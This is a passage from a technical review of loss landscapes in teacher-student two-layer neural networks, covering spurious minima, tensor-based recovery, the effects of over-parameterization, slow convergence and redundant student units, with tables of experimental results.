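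The teacher need not be exactly orthonormal either. Random Gaussian vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so after rotation and rescaling, a random teacher's loss differs only slightly from the orthonormal one. The loss on the surface of the ball exceeds the loss at the center by a definite amount, and a small enough change cannot reverse that. For teachers of the listed sizes, spurious minima therefore exist with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(d)), so exceptions become exponentially rare as d grows. The argument applies only when r stays at 20 or below as d grows, so it does not cover random teachers with r close to d or above it.

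Fixing the output weights at 1 makes the proof easier, but the bad local minima remain when those weights are trained too. Rescaling a ReLU unit's input weights has the same effect as changing its positive output weight, so near these minima, training the output weights adds no functions that small changes to the input weights could not already produce. The minima do gain flat directions, along which the Hessian eigenvalues are zero.

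The theorem does not cover teachers with fewer than six units. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima for these smaller teachers, but they tested only orthonormal ones. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026), Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues constructed a teacher with three units in two input dimensions, all with positive output weights, that has spurious minima for students of every width from three upward. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Six units is therefore not a general threshold for spurious minima, and widening the student does not always remove them. The same paper proves that, for teachers with positive output weights and input weight vectors that all lie in one plane, adding a trainable linear function of the input to the student removes all spurious minima with non-negative student output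 weights, provided that m ≥ r.

### How often students get trapped

Spurious minima matter little if training almost never reaches them, so Safran and Shamir also measured how often it does. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for every teacher width r up to 20 and every student width from r to 20, for a total of 210 pairs of widths and 210,000 runs. The input dimension equaled r, each starting weight was an independent normal variable with variance 1/r, and the step size was 0.1.

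The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum and the average loss there.

| Teacher width r | Trapped, m = r | Average loss | Trapped, m = r + 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | none | – |
| 7 | 5.5% | 0.023 | none | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.021 |
| 9 | 21.8% | 0.020 | none | – |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% | 0.018 |
| 11 | 45.5% | 0.022 | 0.1% | 0.017 |
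| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.3% | 0.016 |
| 13 | 73.0% | 0.022 | 1.5% | 0.038 |
| 14 | 73.6% | 0.023 | 5.5% | 0.033 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% | 0.032 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 0.027 | 18.0% | 0.031 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 0.027 | 20.9% | 0.031 |
| 18 | 90.0% | 0.029 | 36.9% | 0.028 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% | 0.027 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.033 | not run | – |

Same-size students almost always succeeded when the teacher had r = 6 units but almost always failed when it had r = 20. The input dimension d equaled r throughout, so a change in r/d cannot explain the rise in failures.

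Slow progress near saddle points cannot explain the failures either, because nearly every failed run passed the test for a true local minimum. The exceptions were 0.9% of runs for r = m = 20 and, with one extra unit, 0.1% of runs for r = 15 and 2.4% for r = 17. If these unverified runs also count as failures, about 5% of same-size students reached zero loss at r = 20.

One extra unit prevented most failures, but it helped less as the teacher grew, and about half of the runs still failed at r = 19. With two or more extra units, no run got stuck, and later work on why extra width helps started from this observation. The minima that still trapped students with one extra unit were also flatter, with a smallest Hessian eigenvalue averaging between 0.0015 and 0.0077, compared with 0.03 or more for same-size students with r ≥ 10.

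The entries marked "none" are weaker evidence than the others. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which is the rate measured at r = 6, so rarely visited minima could exist for r = 5 or for m = r + 2. The gap at r = 9 with one extra unit is probably chance, because each neighboring entry is based on a single trapped run.

At r = 6, all three trapped runs ended at the same point, apart from the order of the units. Five student units each nearly matched a teacher unit, but the sixth did not. Huang and colleagues later grouped such minima into families by how many student units point away from the teacher vectors.

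Trapped students still approximate their teachers well, although they fail if the goal is to recover the teacher's weights. The best linear function plus a constant has a loss of (r/2)(¼ − 1/(2π)), or about 0.045r, which is 0.27 for r = 6 and 0.91 for r = 20. The average trapped student's loss is about 9% of that for r = 6 and 4% for r = 20. These experiments therefore refute the belief that there are no bad minima, but they are compatible with the milder view that local minima have losses close to the global minimum.

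### Recovering a teacher by another route

The trapped students failed under a particular procedure: gradient descent on the squared loss from a random start. Ge and colleagues showed in 2017 that changing the loss can be enough to remove the traps. They began by rewriting the squared loss. For a vector v, let v^⊗k be the array of all products of k of its coordinates, called a tensor of order k. For k = 1 this is v itself, and for k = 2 it is the matrix vvᵀ. If all weight vectors have length one and all output weights are 1, the loss is

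L = ½ Σₖ cₖ² ‖Σᵢ vᵢ^⊗k − Σᵢ wᵢ^⊗k‖²

where the numbers cₖ depend only on the activation function. The student thus has to match the teacher's tensors of many orders at once. For ReLU, cₖ is zero for odd k from 3 upward.

With an orthonormal teacher and r = d, the second-order sum is the identity matrix for any set of perpendicular unit vectors, so it doesn't identify the teacher, but the fourth-order sum does. When Ge and colleagues kept only orders 2 and 4 in the loss, stochastic gradient descent found the teacher in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always would. They then designed a more complicated loss and proved that all its local minima are global and correspond to the teacher's weights. The result requires positive output weights and linearly independent input weight vectors. The student needs no extra units, so the teacher's size alone does not make the problem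 hard.

Tensor methods can also estimate the teacher directly from averages over the data. Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, proposed such a method for two-layer networks because gradient descent can get stuck, and proved that it works under certain non-degeneracy conditions. Zhong and colleagues used tensors only to find a good starting point:

1. Average the teacher's output multiplied by suitable polynomials of the input. For Gaussian inputs, this estimates weighted sums of the teacher's vvᵀ matrices and higher-order tensors.
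2. Use the matrix to find the r-dimensional space that contains the teacher's input weight vectors.
3. Decompose a small r × r × r tensor within that space to estimate their directions, and then work out their lengths and the signs of the output weights.
4. Run gradient descent from these estimates.

They tested this with five hidden units, ten input dimensions, 10,000 samples and the squared ReLU activation, max(0, z)². Gradient descent converged from the tensor estimate, but training all weights from a random start did not converge, even with more iterations. Starting from random input weights did work when the output weights were fixed at their correct values. The unknown output weights were therefore a large part of the difficulty in this test.

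Zhong and colleagues proved that the whole procedure works for smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, but their proof does not cover the plain ReLU. Their method relies on a known input distribution and linearly independent teacher vectors, so the guarantee excludes teachers with more units than input dimensions. *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy* (Fu, Chi and Liang, 2018) gives a similar guarantee for sigmoid networks that classify their inputs.

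Livni and colleagues review proofs that, under standard assumptions in cryptography and complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn every small two-layer teacher network from arbitrary input distributions, even if the student may be larger than the teacher. These proofs concern worst cases and do not apply to the orthonormal teachers with Gaussian inputs on which Safran and Shamir's students got stuck.

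## Why a slightly wider student succeeds more often, 2018 to 2021

In Safran and Shamir's runs, one extra hidden unit prevented most failures, and two prevented all of them. Rumelhart and colleagues had the idea that extra connections open paths around barriers, and two papers worked out parts of it mathematically. Şimşek and colleagues counted how many more solutions a wider student has. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) calculated how the curvature at a trap changes when the student gains a unit.

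### Counting the solutions

Spare units give a student two new ways to reach zero loss. Several student units can copy the same teacher unit if their output weights add up to that unit's output weight. Spare units can also form groups in which all units have the same input weight vector, which can take any value, and output weights that add up to zero, so the group contributes nothing to the output. Şimşek and colleagues proved that there are no other zero-loss solutions if the inputs cover the whole space and the activation function is smooth and has no symmetry around zero. To check this, they trained 50 students of width 10 on a teacher of width 4. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group that cancelled.

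The smallest case can be listed in full. Let the teacher have two units, A and B, and the student three. The student's units can be arranged in these ways:

- One teacher unit appears twice: AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB or BBA. The two copies can divide the output weight between them in any proportion, so each arrangement is a line of solutions.
- Each teacher unit appears once and the third unit, x, has output weight zero: ABx, AxB, xAB, BAx, BxA or xBA. The input weights of x are free, so each arrangement is a d-dimensional space of solutions.

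That makes 12 subspaces, all connected. Starting from ABx, the student can change x's input weights to match A's, which gives ABA. It can then shift the output weight from the first copy of A to the second, which frees the first unit and gives xBA. The loss stays at zero throughout. Two more such exchanges give BxA and then BAx, with A and B swapped. A same-size student has only the isolated solutions AB and BA, with a barrier between them. Şimşek and colleagues proved that one extra unit is enough to connect all r! solutions for any r.

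Widening the student also multiplies the bad critical points. If C is the best network with a single unit, the three-unit student has a plane of critical points CCC, where all units share C's input weights and their output weights add up to C's. Fukumizu and Amari found these critical points by splitting units. Adding a spare unit with output weight zero to C does not generally give a critical point, because the student still makes errors that the spare unit could reduce. A solution has no errors left, so a spare unit with output weight zero can have any input weights. This difference favors the solutions over the bad critical points as the student widens.

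For the general count, let G(q, m) be the number of ways to assign m student units to q different units so that each of the q is used at least once:

G(q, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(q−i) C(q, i) i^m, with i from 1 to q

Here C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from q. A critical point of a narrower network with q < r units, all different, produces G(q, m) critical subspaces in the student. The number of solution subspaces is

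T(r, m) = G(r, m) + Σᵤ C(m, u) G(r, m − u) b(u), with u from 1 to m − r

where u is the number of units that cancel out and b(u) is the number of ways to divide them into groups: 1, 2, 5, 15 and so on. For r = 2 and m = 3, G(2, 3) = 2³ − 2 = 6 and the second term is 3 · 2 · 1 = 6, which gives the 12 subspaces listed above.

To compare the two totals, we also need the number of critical points in each narrower network, which is unknown. Şimşek and colleagues plotted the ratio on the assumption that there is one for each width. For a teacher with ten units, this assumption gives the following numbers:

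| Student width m | Solution subspaces | Critical subspaces | Critical per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 99 million | 27 |
| 11 | 240 million | 1.4 billion | 5.8 |
| 12 | 9.1 billion | 18.8 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 259 billion | 244 billion | 0.94 |
| 14 | 6.3 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 0.48 |

The ratio falls below one at ρ = 1.3 in this case, and at ρ = 1.25 for a teacher with four units. As r grows, the crossing point rises toward about 1.47, so a fixed number of extra units is not enough to keep the ratio low. With one extra unit and a large r, the subspaces from networks of width r − 1 alone outnumber the solution subspaces by a factor of about r/4. If the student is much wider than the teacher, the ratio shrinks at least as fast as ((r − 1)/r)^m.

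### What the count leaves out

The success rate depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction, the regions from which training flows to a given end point, and the formulas that count subspaces don't give these sizes. Both types of subspace have zero volume in the space of all weights, so a random start practically never lies on either. Martinelli and colleagues make a similar objection, calling the ratio a "static" view that leaves out the dynamics of training.

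The count also does not match experiments, and the mismatch runs in both directions. Şimşek and colleagues trained students on a teacher with four sigmoid units and two inputs, using a grid of 1,681 input points. For a student of width 5, the formulas give 360 solution subspaces and 181 critical ones, and sigmoid units allow additional solutions. Only a fraction of the 50 random starts succeeded at that width, while students of width 45 succeeded every time. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, students with 20 units never got stuck on teachers with 18, although the ratio of critical to solution subspaces at those widths is well above one. This second comparison is looser because they used ReLU units, which the formulas don't cover.

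A more basic problem is that the count omits the traps. A critical point that comes from a narrower network lies on a flat subspace, so its Hessian has zero eigenvalues. This is also true for ReLU units with fixed output weights, since a unit w can be split into αw and (1 − α)w for any α between 0 and 1. At the minima that Safran and Shamir verified, the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, so none of these minima can come from a narrower network. Şimşek and colleagues acknowledge that some critical points may not come from symmetry.

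Many of the critical points in the count are saddles. Şimşek and colleagues proved that a saddle with a direction of negative curvature in the narrower network produces only saddles in the wider one, but they left open whether the same is true of all the points they counted. The ratio may therefore be a better guide to delays than to failures. They found some evidence of such delays when they trained softplus networks on 10,000 MNIST digits. In the narrow networks, the gradient shrank and then grew again, as it does when training passes a saddle. The plateau became shorter as the width increased, and the gradient had no sharp dip in the wider networks.

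### Splitting a unit can remove a trap

Safran and colleagues used the same setting as Safran and Shamir, with an orthonormal ReLU teacher and all output weights fixed at 1. They considered a student stuck at a local minimum and replaced one of its units, wᵢ, with two units, αwᵢ and (1 − α)wᵢ. As with Fukumizu and Amari's splits, the result is still a critical point, but the two units can now move in different directions.

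The curvature for moving a single unit, with all others fixed, is the matrix ½I + Bᵢ, where I is the identity matrix and

Bᵢ = Σⱼ h(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σⱼ h(wᵢ, vⱼ)

h(w, v) = (‖v‖ sin θ / (2π‖w‖)) (I − ŵŵᵀ + nnᵀ)

The first sum is over the other student units and the second is over the teacher units. Here θ is the angle between w and v, ŵ is w scaled to length one, and n is the unit vector perpendicular to w in the plane of w and v. The matrix h has no negative eigenvalues, so the other student units make the curvature more positive and the teacher units make it more negative.

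At a local minimum, ½I outweighs any negative part of Bᵢ. However, if one copy moves by z and the other by −z, their sum stays the same and the ½I terms cancel. The remaining curvature is

zᵀBᵢz / (α(1 − α))

so the split point is a saddle whenever Bᵢ has a negative eigenvalue. This is easy to check for the two perpendicular teachers of the earlier sections. The best single student has length 1.511 and makes an angle of 45° with each teacher. In the direction from one teacher toward the other, zᵀBᵢz is −0.298 for a z of length one. Splitting the unit equally multiplies this by four, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the combined move, gives −0.596, the eigenvalue that Li and colleagues found at the saddle.

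The theorem of Safran and colleagues applies when the stuck student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most r. Some unit then has a negative eigenvalue in Bᵢ, and splitting that unit gives a saddle for every α between 0 and 1. Safran and colleagues could not prove that every local minimum meets the length condition, and the bound they proved for a same-size student is r times larger.

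They therefore tested the condition on same-size students for every r from 6 to 100, with 500 ordinary random starts and 100 starts from very large weights at each width. All the local minima they found met the condition, usually with a total length slightly below r. At every such minimum, Bᵢ had a negative eigenvalue for every unit, so splitting any unit would have produced a saddle. Splitting a unit of a zero-loss student, by contrast, always gives another zero-loss student.

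The splitting argument explains why the local minima that trap a same-size student stop being minima in a wider one. As Safran and colleagues note, it does not rule out new minima that appear only in the wider student. Safran and Shamir verified minima for students with one extra unit, and these must be new because they lack the flat direction that a split always creates. The argument therefore cannot predict how often a wider student succeeds.

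### Guarantees for infinite width

Another approach is to let the student's width grow without limit. If the output is an average over the hidden units, an infinitely wide student is described by a distribution μ over pairs of output weight and input weight vector:

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) dμ(a, w)

The output is linear in the distribution μ, so the squared loss is convex in μ. All r! orderings of a solution's units correspond to the same distribution. Mixing distributions also differs from averaging weights. The midpoint of (v₁, v₂) and (v₂, v₁) in weight space is not a solution, but an equal mixture of their distributions still contains both v₁ and v₂ and has zero loss.

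Gradient descent moves individual units and cannot reshape μ freely, so convexity in μ does not guarantee that it reaches a global minimum. Chizat and Bach (2018) showed in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport* that the infinite-width gradient flow, if it converges, converges to a global minimum, provided that the starting distribution covers all directions and some technical conditions hold. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, approximated the training of wide finite networks with an equation for how the distribution changes, and bounded the error of this approximation.

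Neither result shows whether a teacher with ten units needs a student with 12 units or 12,000. Chizat and Bach's theorem applies in the limit of infinite width and doesn't give a finite width that is sufficient. Mei and colleagues' error bound shrinks with width but grows with training time, so it is of little use for a narrow student that spends a long time on a plateau. A guarantee in the limit also allows traps at every finite width, such as those that Zimmermann and colleagues constructed for a three-unit teacher, provided that random starts reach them less and less often as width grows.

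Neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates very wide networks by a linear method with fixed features, has the same limitation. Safran and colleagues cite an earlier proof that such methods cannot explain how even one ReLU unit is learned unless the student's width is exponential in d. They conclude that the theory cannot explain why adding just a few units helps.

### The landscape near a solution

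Safran and colleagues proved that the loss is better behaved around a same-size student's solutions than around a wider student's, even though wider students succeed more often. For a same-size student, every Hessian eigenvalue at a solution is at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. The loss is therefore strongly convex nearby, meaning that it curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount, and gradient descent from a close enough start converges exponentially fast. For a student with any number of extra units, every neighborhood of a solution at which all student vectors are nonzero contains points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss is not convex near such a solution.

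An example with one teacher unit v of length one and two student units shows why. Let both student units equal v/2, which is a solution, and tilt them together by a small angle θ. Bᵢ for each student unit then contains only the negative term from the teacher, so moving the two units apart lowers the loss. The curvature in that direction is about −(2/π) sin θ, which is negative for any small θ > 0.

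The loss is also unusually flat in some directions. Let the students be ½v + εu and ½v − εu, where u has length one and is perpendicular to v. Their sum is still v, so they make an error only on inputs for which their weighted sums have opposite signs. The share of such inputs is proportional to ε, and the squared error on them is proportional to ε², which gives a loss proportional to ε³. For Gaussian inputs, the result for small ε is

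L ≈ (4/(3π)) ε³ ≈ 0.42 ε³

Near an ordinary minimum, the loss is proportional to ε², so the gradient is much larger close to the solution. The same calculation applies to one duplicated unit of any larger ReLU teacher if the remaining student units match their teacher units exactly.

These flat directions are rare. Safran and colleagues studied students with the same number of copies of each teacher unit and moved the copies sideways from a solution. To leading order, the curvature along the line back to the solution is positive unless the movements cancel within every group of copies of the same unit, and random movements almost never cancel exactly. They also proved that gradient descent with a little added noise converges from a nearby start for functions with a similar property. Applying that result to the ReLU loss requires a conjecture that their experiments support but they did not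 prove.

### Slower convergence at the end

Training tends to end up in these flat directions because it removes all other errors faster. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) calculates the effect for a teacher with one ReLU unit. The loss falls exponentially with training time t if the student also has one unit, but only in proportion to 1/t³ if it has two or more.

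The two symmetric students above, which Xu and Du use as their first example, show where the exponent comes from. The gradient of a loss proportional to ε³ is proportional to ε², and gradient flow gives

dε/dt ≈ −(2/π) ε²

The solution approaches ε = π/(2t), and inserting this into the loss gives L ≈ π²/(6t³), or about 1.6/t³. The loss of a single student unit near the solution shrinks like e^(−t).

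How much this matters depends on the threshold for zero loss. Getting below Safran and Shamir's threshold of 10⁻³ takes the two students about 12 units of time and a single student starting near zero about 6. Getting below the 10⁻¹⁸ that Sandbrink and colleagues require takes the pair about 1.2 million units and the single student about 40. An experimenter who uses a strict threshold and a limited number of steps could therefore count a wide student as a failure even though it is steadily approaching the solution.

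Xu and Du divide training from a random start into three phases. The student vectors first turn toward the teacher while they are still short. They then grow until their combined length nearly matches the teacher's. The remaining difference in length shrinks roughly like e^(−mt/2), where m is the number of student units and t is training time, so extra units speed up this phase. In the last phase, the small sideways differences between the student vectors disappear slowly. A wider student can therefore train faster early on but more slowly at the end.

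Xu and Du proved that gradient descent from small random weights reaches zero loss with high probability, and that under gradient flow from such starts the loss cannot fall faster than 1/t³. Exceptions, such as students whose neurons all start with identical weights, have probability zero under a random start. The proof needs extremely small starting weights, with a standard deviation that shrinks like m⁻⁴²²⁶ as the student's width m grows. However, simulations with a standard deviation of 0.1 showed the same slowdown for every width above one, so the effect does not seem to depend on such small weights.

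The exact rate has been proved only for a teacher with a single unit. For larger orthonormal teachers, Safran and colleagues showed that a standard condition for exponential convergence, that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, fails near the solutions of every wider student. Along the flat direction, the squared gradient is proportional to ε⁴ and the loss to ε³, so their ratio goes to zero as ε does. Xu and Du also cite simulations with S-shaped units in which the loss fell like 1/t². They cite proofs of a similar slowdown when a model of data clusters has more components than it needs.

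Extra width can also reduce accuracy when training time is short. Martinelli and colleagues trained students of different widths for the same short time, and the error rose again for the widest ones. They suggest using such runs to choose a student's width when the teacher's is unknown.

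## The experiment with 150 synthetic teachers, 2023 to 2024

Safran and Shamir's orthonormal teachers have positive output weights, no biases and at most as many hidden units as input dimensions. Martinelli and colleagues dropped all three restrictions and built 150 teachers with biases, output weights of both signs and up to four hidden units per input dimension. They trained students of four widths on each teacher. They wanted to recover a teacher's weights from its outputs, so they needed students with zero or near-zero loss.

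### Building the teachers

A hidden unit with a bias b computes a·g(w·x + b), where g is the activation function. The inputs for which w·x + b = 0 form a line if d = 2 and a hyperplane in general, and the unit's response changes most sharply around it. Martinelli and colleagues built each teacher in four steps:

1. For each hidden unit, draw every input weight from −1, 0 and 1, the output weight from −1 and 1, and the bias from 0, ±√3/3 and ±2√3/3.
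2. Draw again if two units have the same input weights and the same bias, because they would merge into one or cancel.
3. Scale each input weight vector to length one, then multiply both the vector and the bias by 3.
4. Scale the output weights and set an output bias so that the teacher's output has mean 0 and variance 1 over the inputs.

Each input coordinate is uniform between −√3 and √3, so it also has mean 0 and variance 1. The hyperplanes lie at a distance of 0, 0.58 or 1.15 from the origin, and all of them cut through the input region. Multiplying by 3 in the third step makes the response across a hyperplane steeper without moving the hyperplane. Because of the fourth step, a student that always outputs zero has a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 1 on every teacher. The RMSE equals √(2L), where L is the loss.

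The activation function is

g(z) = softplus(z) + sigmoid(4z)

where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a rounded version of ReLU and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Each of the two has a symmetry: softplus(z) − softplus(−z) = z, and sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1. With softplus alone, a student unit could have a teacher unit's input weights and bias with all signs reversed, and other units could supply the difference, which is only a linear function. The sum g has no such symmetry, so a student at zero loss must contain the teacher's own input weight vectors.

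### Why the targets resemble XOR

A teacher with two units in two dimensions shows the resemblance. Its units have input weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both have output weight 1 and bias −√3/3. Before the final scaling, the teacher's output is about 3.6 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and about 0.3 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is XOR with the labels swapped. Reversing the signs of all inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the output has no linear correlation with any input. With two perpendicular ReLU teachers, a linear correlation first turns a student with small weights in a useful direction, but this teacher doesn't provide one.

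Adding more units with parallel hyperplanes produces stripes and checkerboards. Martinelli and colleagues consider these targets harder to learn than teachers with random weights, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. They also consider their tasks harder than committee machines, where the output only averages the hidden units.

The construction gives parallel hyperplanes much more often when d is small. In two dimensions, the eight possible nonzero weight vectors lie along only four lines, so every teacher with eight units has parallel hyperplanes, as do about nine in ten teachers with four units. In four dimensions there are 40 lines, and about half of the eight-unit teachers have a parallel pair. In eight dimensions there are 3,280 lines, and fewer than 1% of the eight-unit teachers have one. Most teachers with d ≥ 8 are therefore much closer to random ones,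 apart from their biases.

Sandbrink and colleagues trained ReLU students on ten teachers with exactly parallel hyperplanes. These students succeeded more often than students of teachers with nearly parallel hyperplanes, so parallel hyperplanes alone do not explain the difficulty either.

### The training protocol

Martinelli and colleagues drew ten teachers for each combination of d = 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 with r = 2, 4 or 8, so r/d ranged from 1/16 to 4. For each teacher they trained 20 students, or 10 if r = 8, at each of the width factors ρ = 1, 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 2,500 students per width factor and 10,000 overall. Every training step used all 30,000 inputs, so students with the same width and teacher differed only in their random starting weights. The widest student, with 64 units and 32 inputs, has 2,177 trainable parameters, far fewer than the 30,000 data points.

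Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, which can carry a student from one basin of attraction into another. To follow the gradient flow, the group used the software package presented in *MLPGradientFlow* (Brea, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023). The package solves the gradient-flow equation with methods that adapt the step size to the estimated error. In tests on small networks, these methods followed the flow more accurately than gradient descent or the optimizer Adam for the same computing time.

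A precise solver wastes effort near the end, when the basin is settled and only the last digits are missing. Each run therefore had two phases. The first consisted of 5,000 steps of the gradient-flow solver. In the second, same-size students got up to 5,000 steps of Newton's method, which uses the Hessian H to jump toward the minimum of a local quadratic approximation:

Δθ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

Wider students got up to 250 steps of BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature from successive gradients instead of computing it.

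The threshold for zero loss was an RMSE of 10⁻¹⁴, or a loss L of about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. Even a perfect copy of the teacher does not have a loss of exactly zero, because 64-bit arithmetic introduces rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ in each output. Newton's method can get close to this limit, but BFGS usually stalls at a mean squared error of around 10⁻¹⁴ (an RMSE of 10⁻⁷), according to Brea and colleagues. A wide student that is almost at a solution can therefore miss a threshold that an equally close same-size student would meet. This is presumably why Martinelli and colleagues write of "near-zero loss" for the wider students.

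### How often students reached zero loss

Same-size students often got stuck, and more often on teachers with a larger r/d. For one teacher with r = d = 4, none of the 20 same-size students reached zero loss. This result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so it does not show on its own that success is impossible.

Another teacher, with four units and 16 input dimensions, was tested in far more runs, and only 2 of 1,024 same-size students matched it. Its r/d is just 0.25, so a low ratio does not guarantee an easy teacher, whether or not r/d causes the general trend. Teachers of the same size also differed widely in difficulty. Sandbrink and colleagues report that same-size students could learn the easy teachers, while even students twice as wide rarely matched the hard ones.

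Students with ρ ≥ 2 were more likely to come close to zero loss, and they mostly avoided ending at a high loss. The larger r/d was, the more extra width they needed to get close to zero reliably. *A Theory of Finite-Width Neural Networks* relies on the argument that solutions multiply faster than bad critical points as width grows, and it recommends a width factor of at least 2 to 4. That range was enough for many of the 150 teachers, but not for the hardest ones within the training time available.

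### What a success costs

With a fixed amount of compute, a researcher can train many students the same size as the teacher or fewer wide ones. If each run uses c units of compute and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, which uses c/p units of compute.

Martinelli and colleagues made this comparison for the teacher with r = 4 and d = 16. They trained 1,024 students with four units and 128 students with 32 units, and treated the two groups as using equal compute because each wide student is eight times as large. The table's unit of compute is one training run of a same-size student.

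| | Same-size (ρ = 1) | Wide (ρ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,024 | 128 |
| Successes | 2 | 72 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 56% |
| Expected runs per success | 512 | 1.8 |
| Cost of one run | 1 | 8 |
| Expected cost per success | 512 | 14 |
| Cost of a 95% chance of success | about 1,530 | 32 |

A success therefore took about 36 times less compute with the wide students. The exact factor is uncertain because it depends on just two same-size successes in 1,024 runs. The true same-size success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. A same-size success would then take about 140 runs, which is still ten times the compute of a wide one.

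The comparison also assumes that the compute used by a run is proportional to the student's width. This is reasonable for computing gradients, but the Hessian of a student eight times as wide has about 64 times as many entries. If a wide run used 64 units of compute instead of 8, a success would take about 114 units, still less than a quarter of the compute needed with same-size students. The two widths would need equal compute per success if a wide run used 288 times as much as a same-size run.

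More generally, if cost is proportional to width, widening by a factor ρ pays off only if it multiplies the success rate by more than ρ. It can't pay off if the same-size student already succeeds more often than one time in ρ. Safran and Shamir's runs on orthonormal teachers include cases on both sides:

- For r = 6, the same-size student almost always succeeds, at a cost of 1.00 per success. One extra unit raises this to 1.17.
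- For r = 18, the same-size student gets trapped in 90% of runs, so a success costs about 10. With two extra units no run got stuck, and the cost falls to 1.11.

Restarting a same-size student is therefore sensible for easy teachers, but it takes a great deal of compute for hard ones. The 36-fold saving comes from one hard teacher and is not an average over all 150.

### Trapped students and unfinished ones

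The runs that ended above the threshold failed for different reasons. After the Newton phase, same-size students had generally converged to a minimum to machine precision, so most of those that failed were probably trapped there. But wide students of difficult teachers were often still improving when they ran out of steps. Martinelli and colleagues report very slow training for teachers with r/d ≥ 1, which make up 60 of the 150.

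The researchers continued training for one of the hardest teachers, with eight units in two dimensions. The students' losses kept falling slowly in a simulation that took more than a day. The researchers conclude that students with ρ = 8 could learn even the hardest teachers with more time. The falling losses show at least that these students had not settled at a local minimum. The success counts for wide students are therefore lower bounds, and the experiment may understate how much width helps.

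Still, a loss can keep falling without approaching zero. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, later described paths along which the loss falls extremely slowly while the output weights of two units grow without limit in opposite directions. Students on these paths seem to approach a minimum at infinitely large weights, and had losses similar to those at ordinary local minima. A student still improving after a day could be heading toward a solution or following one of these paths.

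These cases are hard to tell apart even with very precise tools. Brea and colleagues trained students of random teachers with 10,000 solver steps and up to 300,000 Newton steps, much more training than in the experiment with 150 teachers, and almost 20% of the runs had still not fully converged. They also found that a tiny gradient and a smallest Hessian eigenvalue near zero do not prove that a student has converged. One run met their strict criterion for convergence because further Newton steps no longer lowered its loss, but judging from its weights, it still seemed to be moving toward a solution.

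### The redundant units of a wide student

Recovering the teacher from a wide student requires knowing what the student's spare units can do. Şimşek and colleagues had identified copies and groups of units that cancel out. Martinelli and colleagues described further types that occur with biases, a limited range of inputs or other common activation functions.

| Type of unit | Input weights and bias | Effect on the output |
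|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Equal to those of a teacher unit | Output weights in the group add up to the teacher unit's |
| Zero | Arbitrary, but shared by the whole group | Output weights add up to zero, so the group has no effect |
| Constant | All input weights zero | A constant, which the output bias can offset |
| Linear | Shared by the group, but with all signs reversed in some units | Output weights add up to zero, and a linear function remains |
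| Linear duplicate | Those of a teacher unit, with all signs reversed in some units | A copy of the teacher unit plus a linear function |
| Off-bound | Hyperplane outside the range of the inputs | Nearly constant or linear |

Duplicates are the simplest case. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) gives an example in which three student units match two teacher units. Two of the student units have the same input weight, and their output weights of 6.62 and 3.38 add up to the output weight of one teacher unit, 10.00.

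The two linear types occur for activation functions such as softplus and ReLU that are the sum of a linear function and an even one, meaning one that is the same for z and −z. A softplus unit with reversed signs computes

a·softplus(−z) = a·softplus(z) − a·z

so it copies the teacher unit except for the linear term −a·z, which a linear group elsewhere in the student has to cancel. In one softplus student with 16 units, four units worked together in this way to replace a single teacher unit. For tanh, reversing the signs of both the input and the output weights changes nothing at all. With these activation functions, the teacher's outputs therefore cannot determine the sign of a unit's input weight vector in isolation.

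Off-bound units appear when the loss is close to but not exactly zero. An off-bound ReLU unit is either inactive for all inputs or active for all inputs. If it is always active, it computes a linear function of the input.

If a small student gets close enough to zero loss, researchers can simplify it by hand. Martinelli and colleagues did this for a ReLU student with 12 units, whose teacher had four units and two inputs. They merged duplicate units, removed units with output weights near zero, and replaced the off-bound units with the linear function they computed. They then merged pairs of units with the same hyperplane but opposite directions, and reversed the signs of units that pointed the wrong way, keeping track of the linear terms at each step. Four units were left and the linear terms summed to zero, which confirmed that the student and the teacher computed the same function.

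### From several wide students back to the teacher

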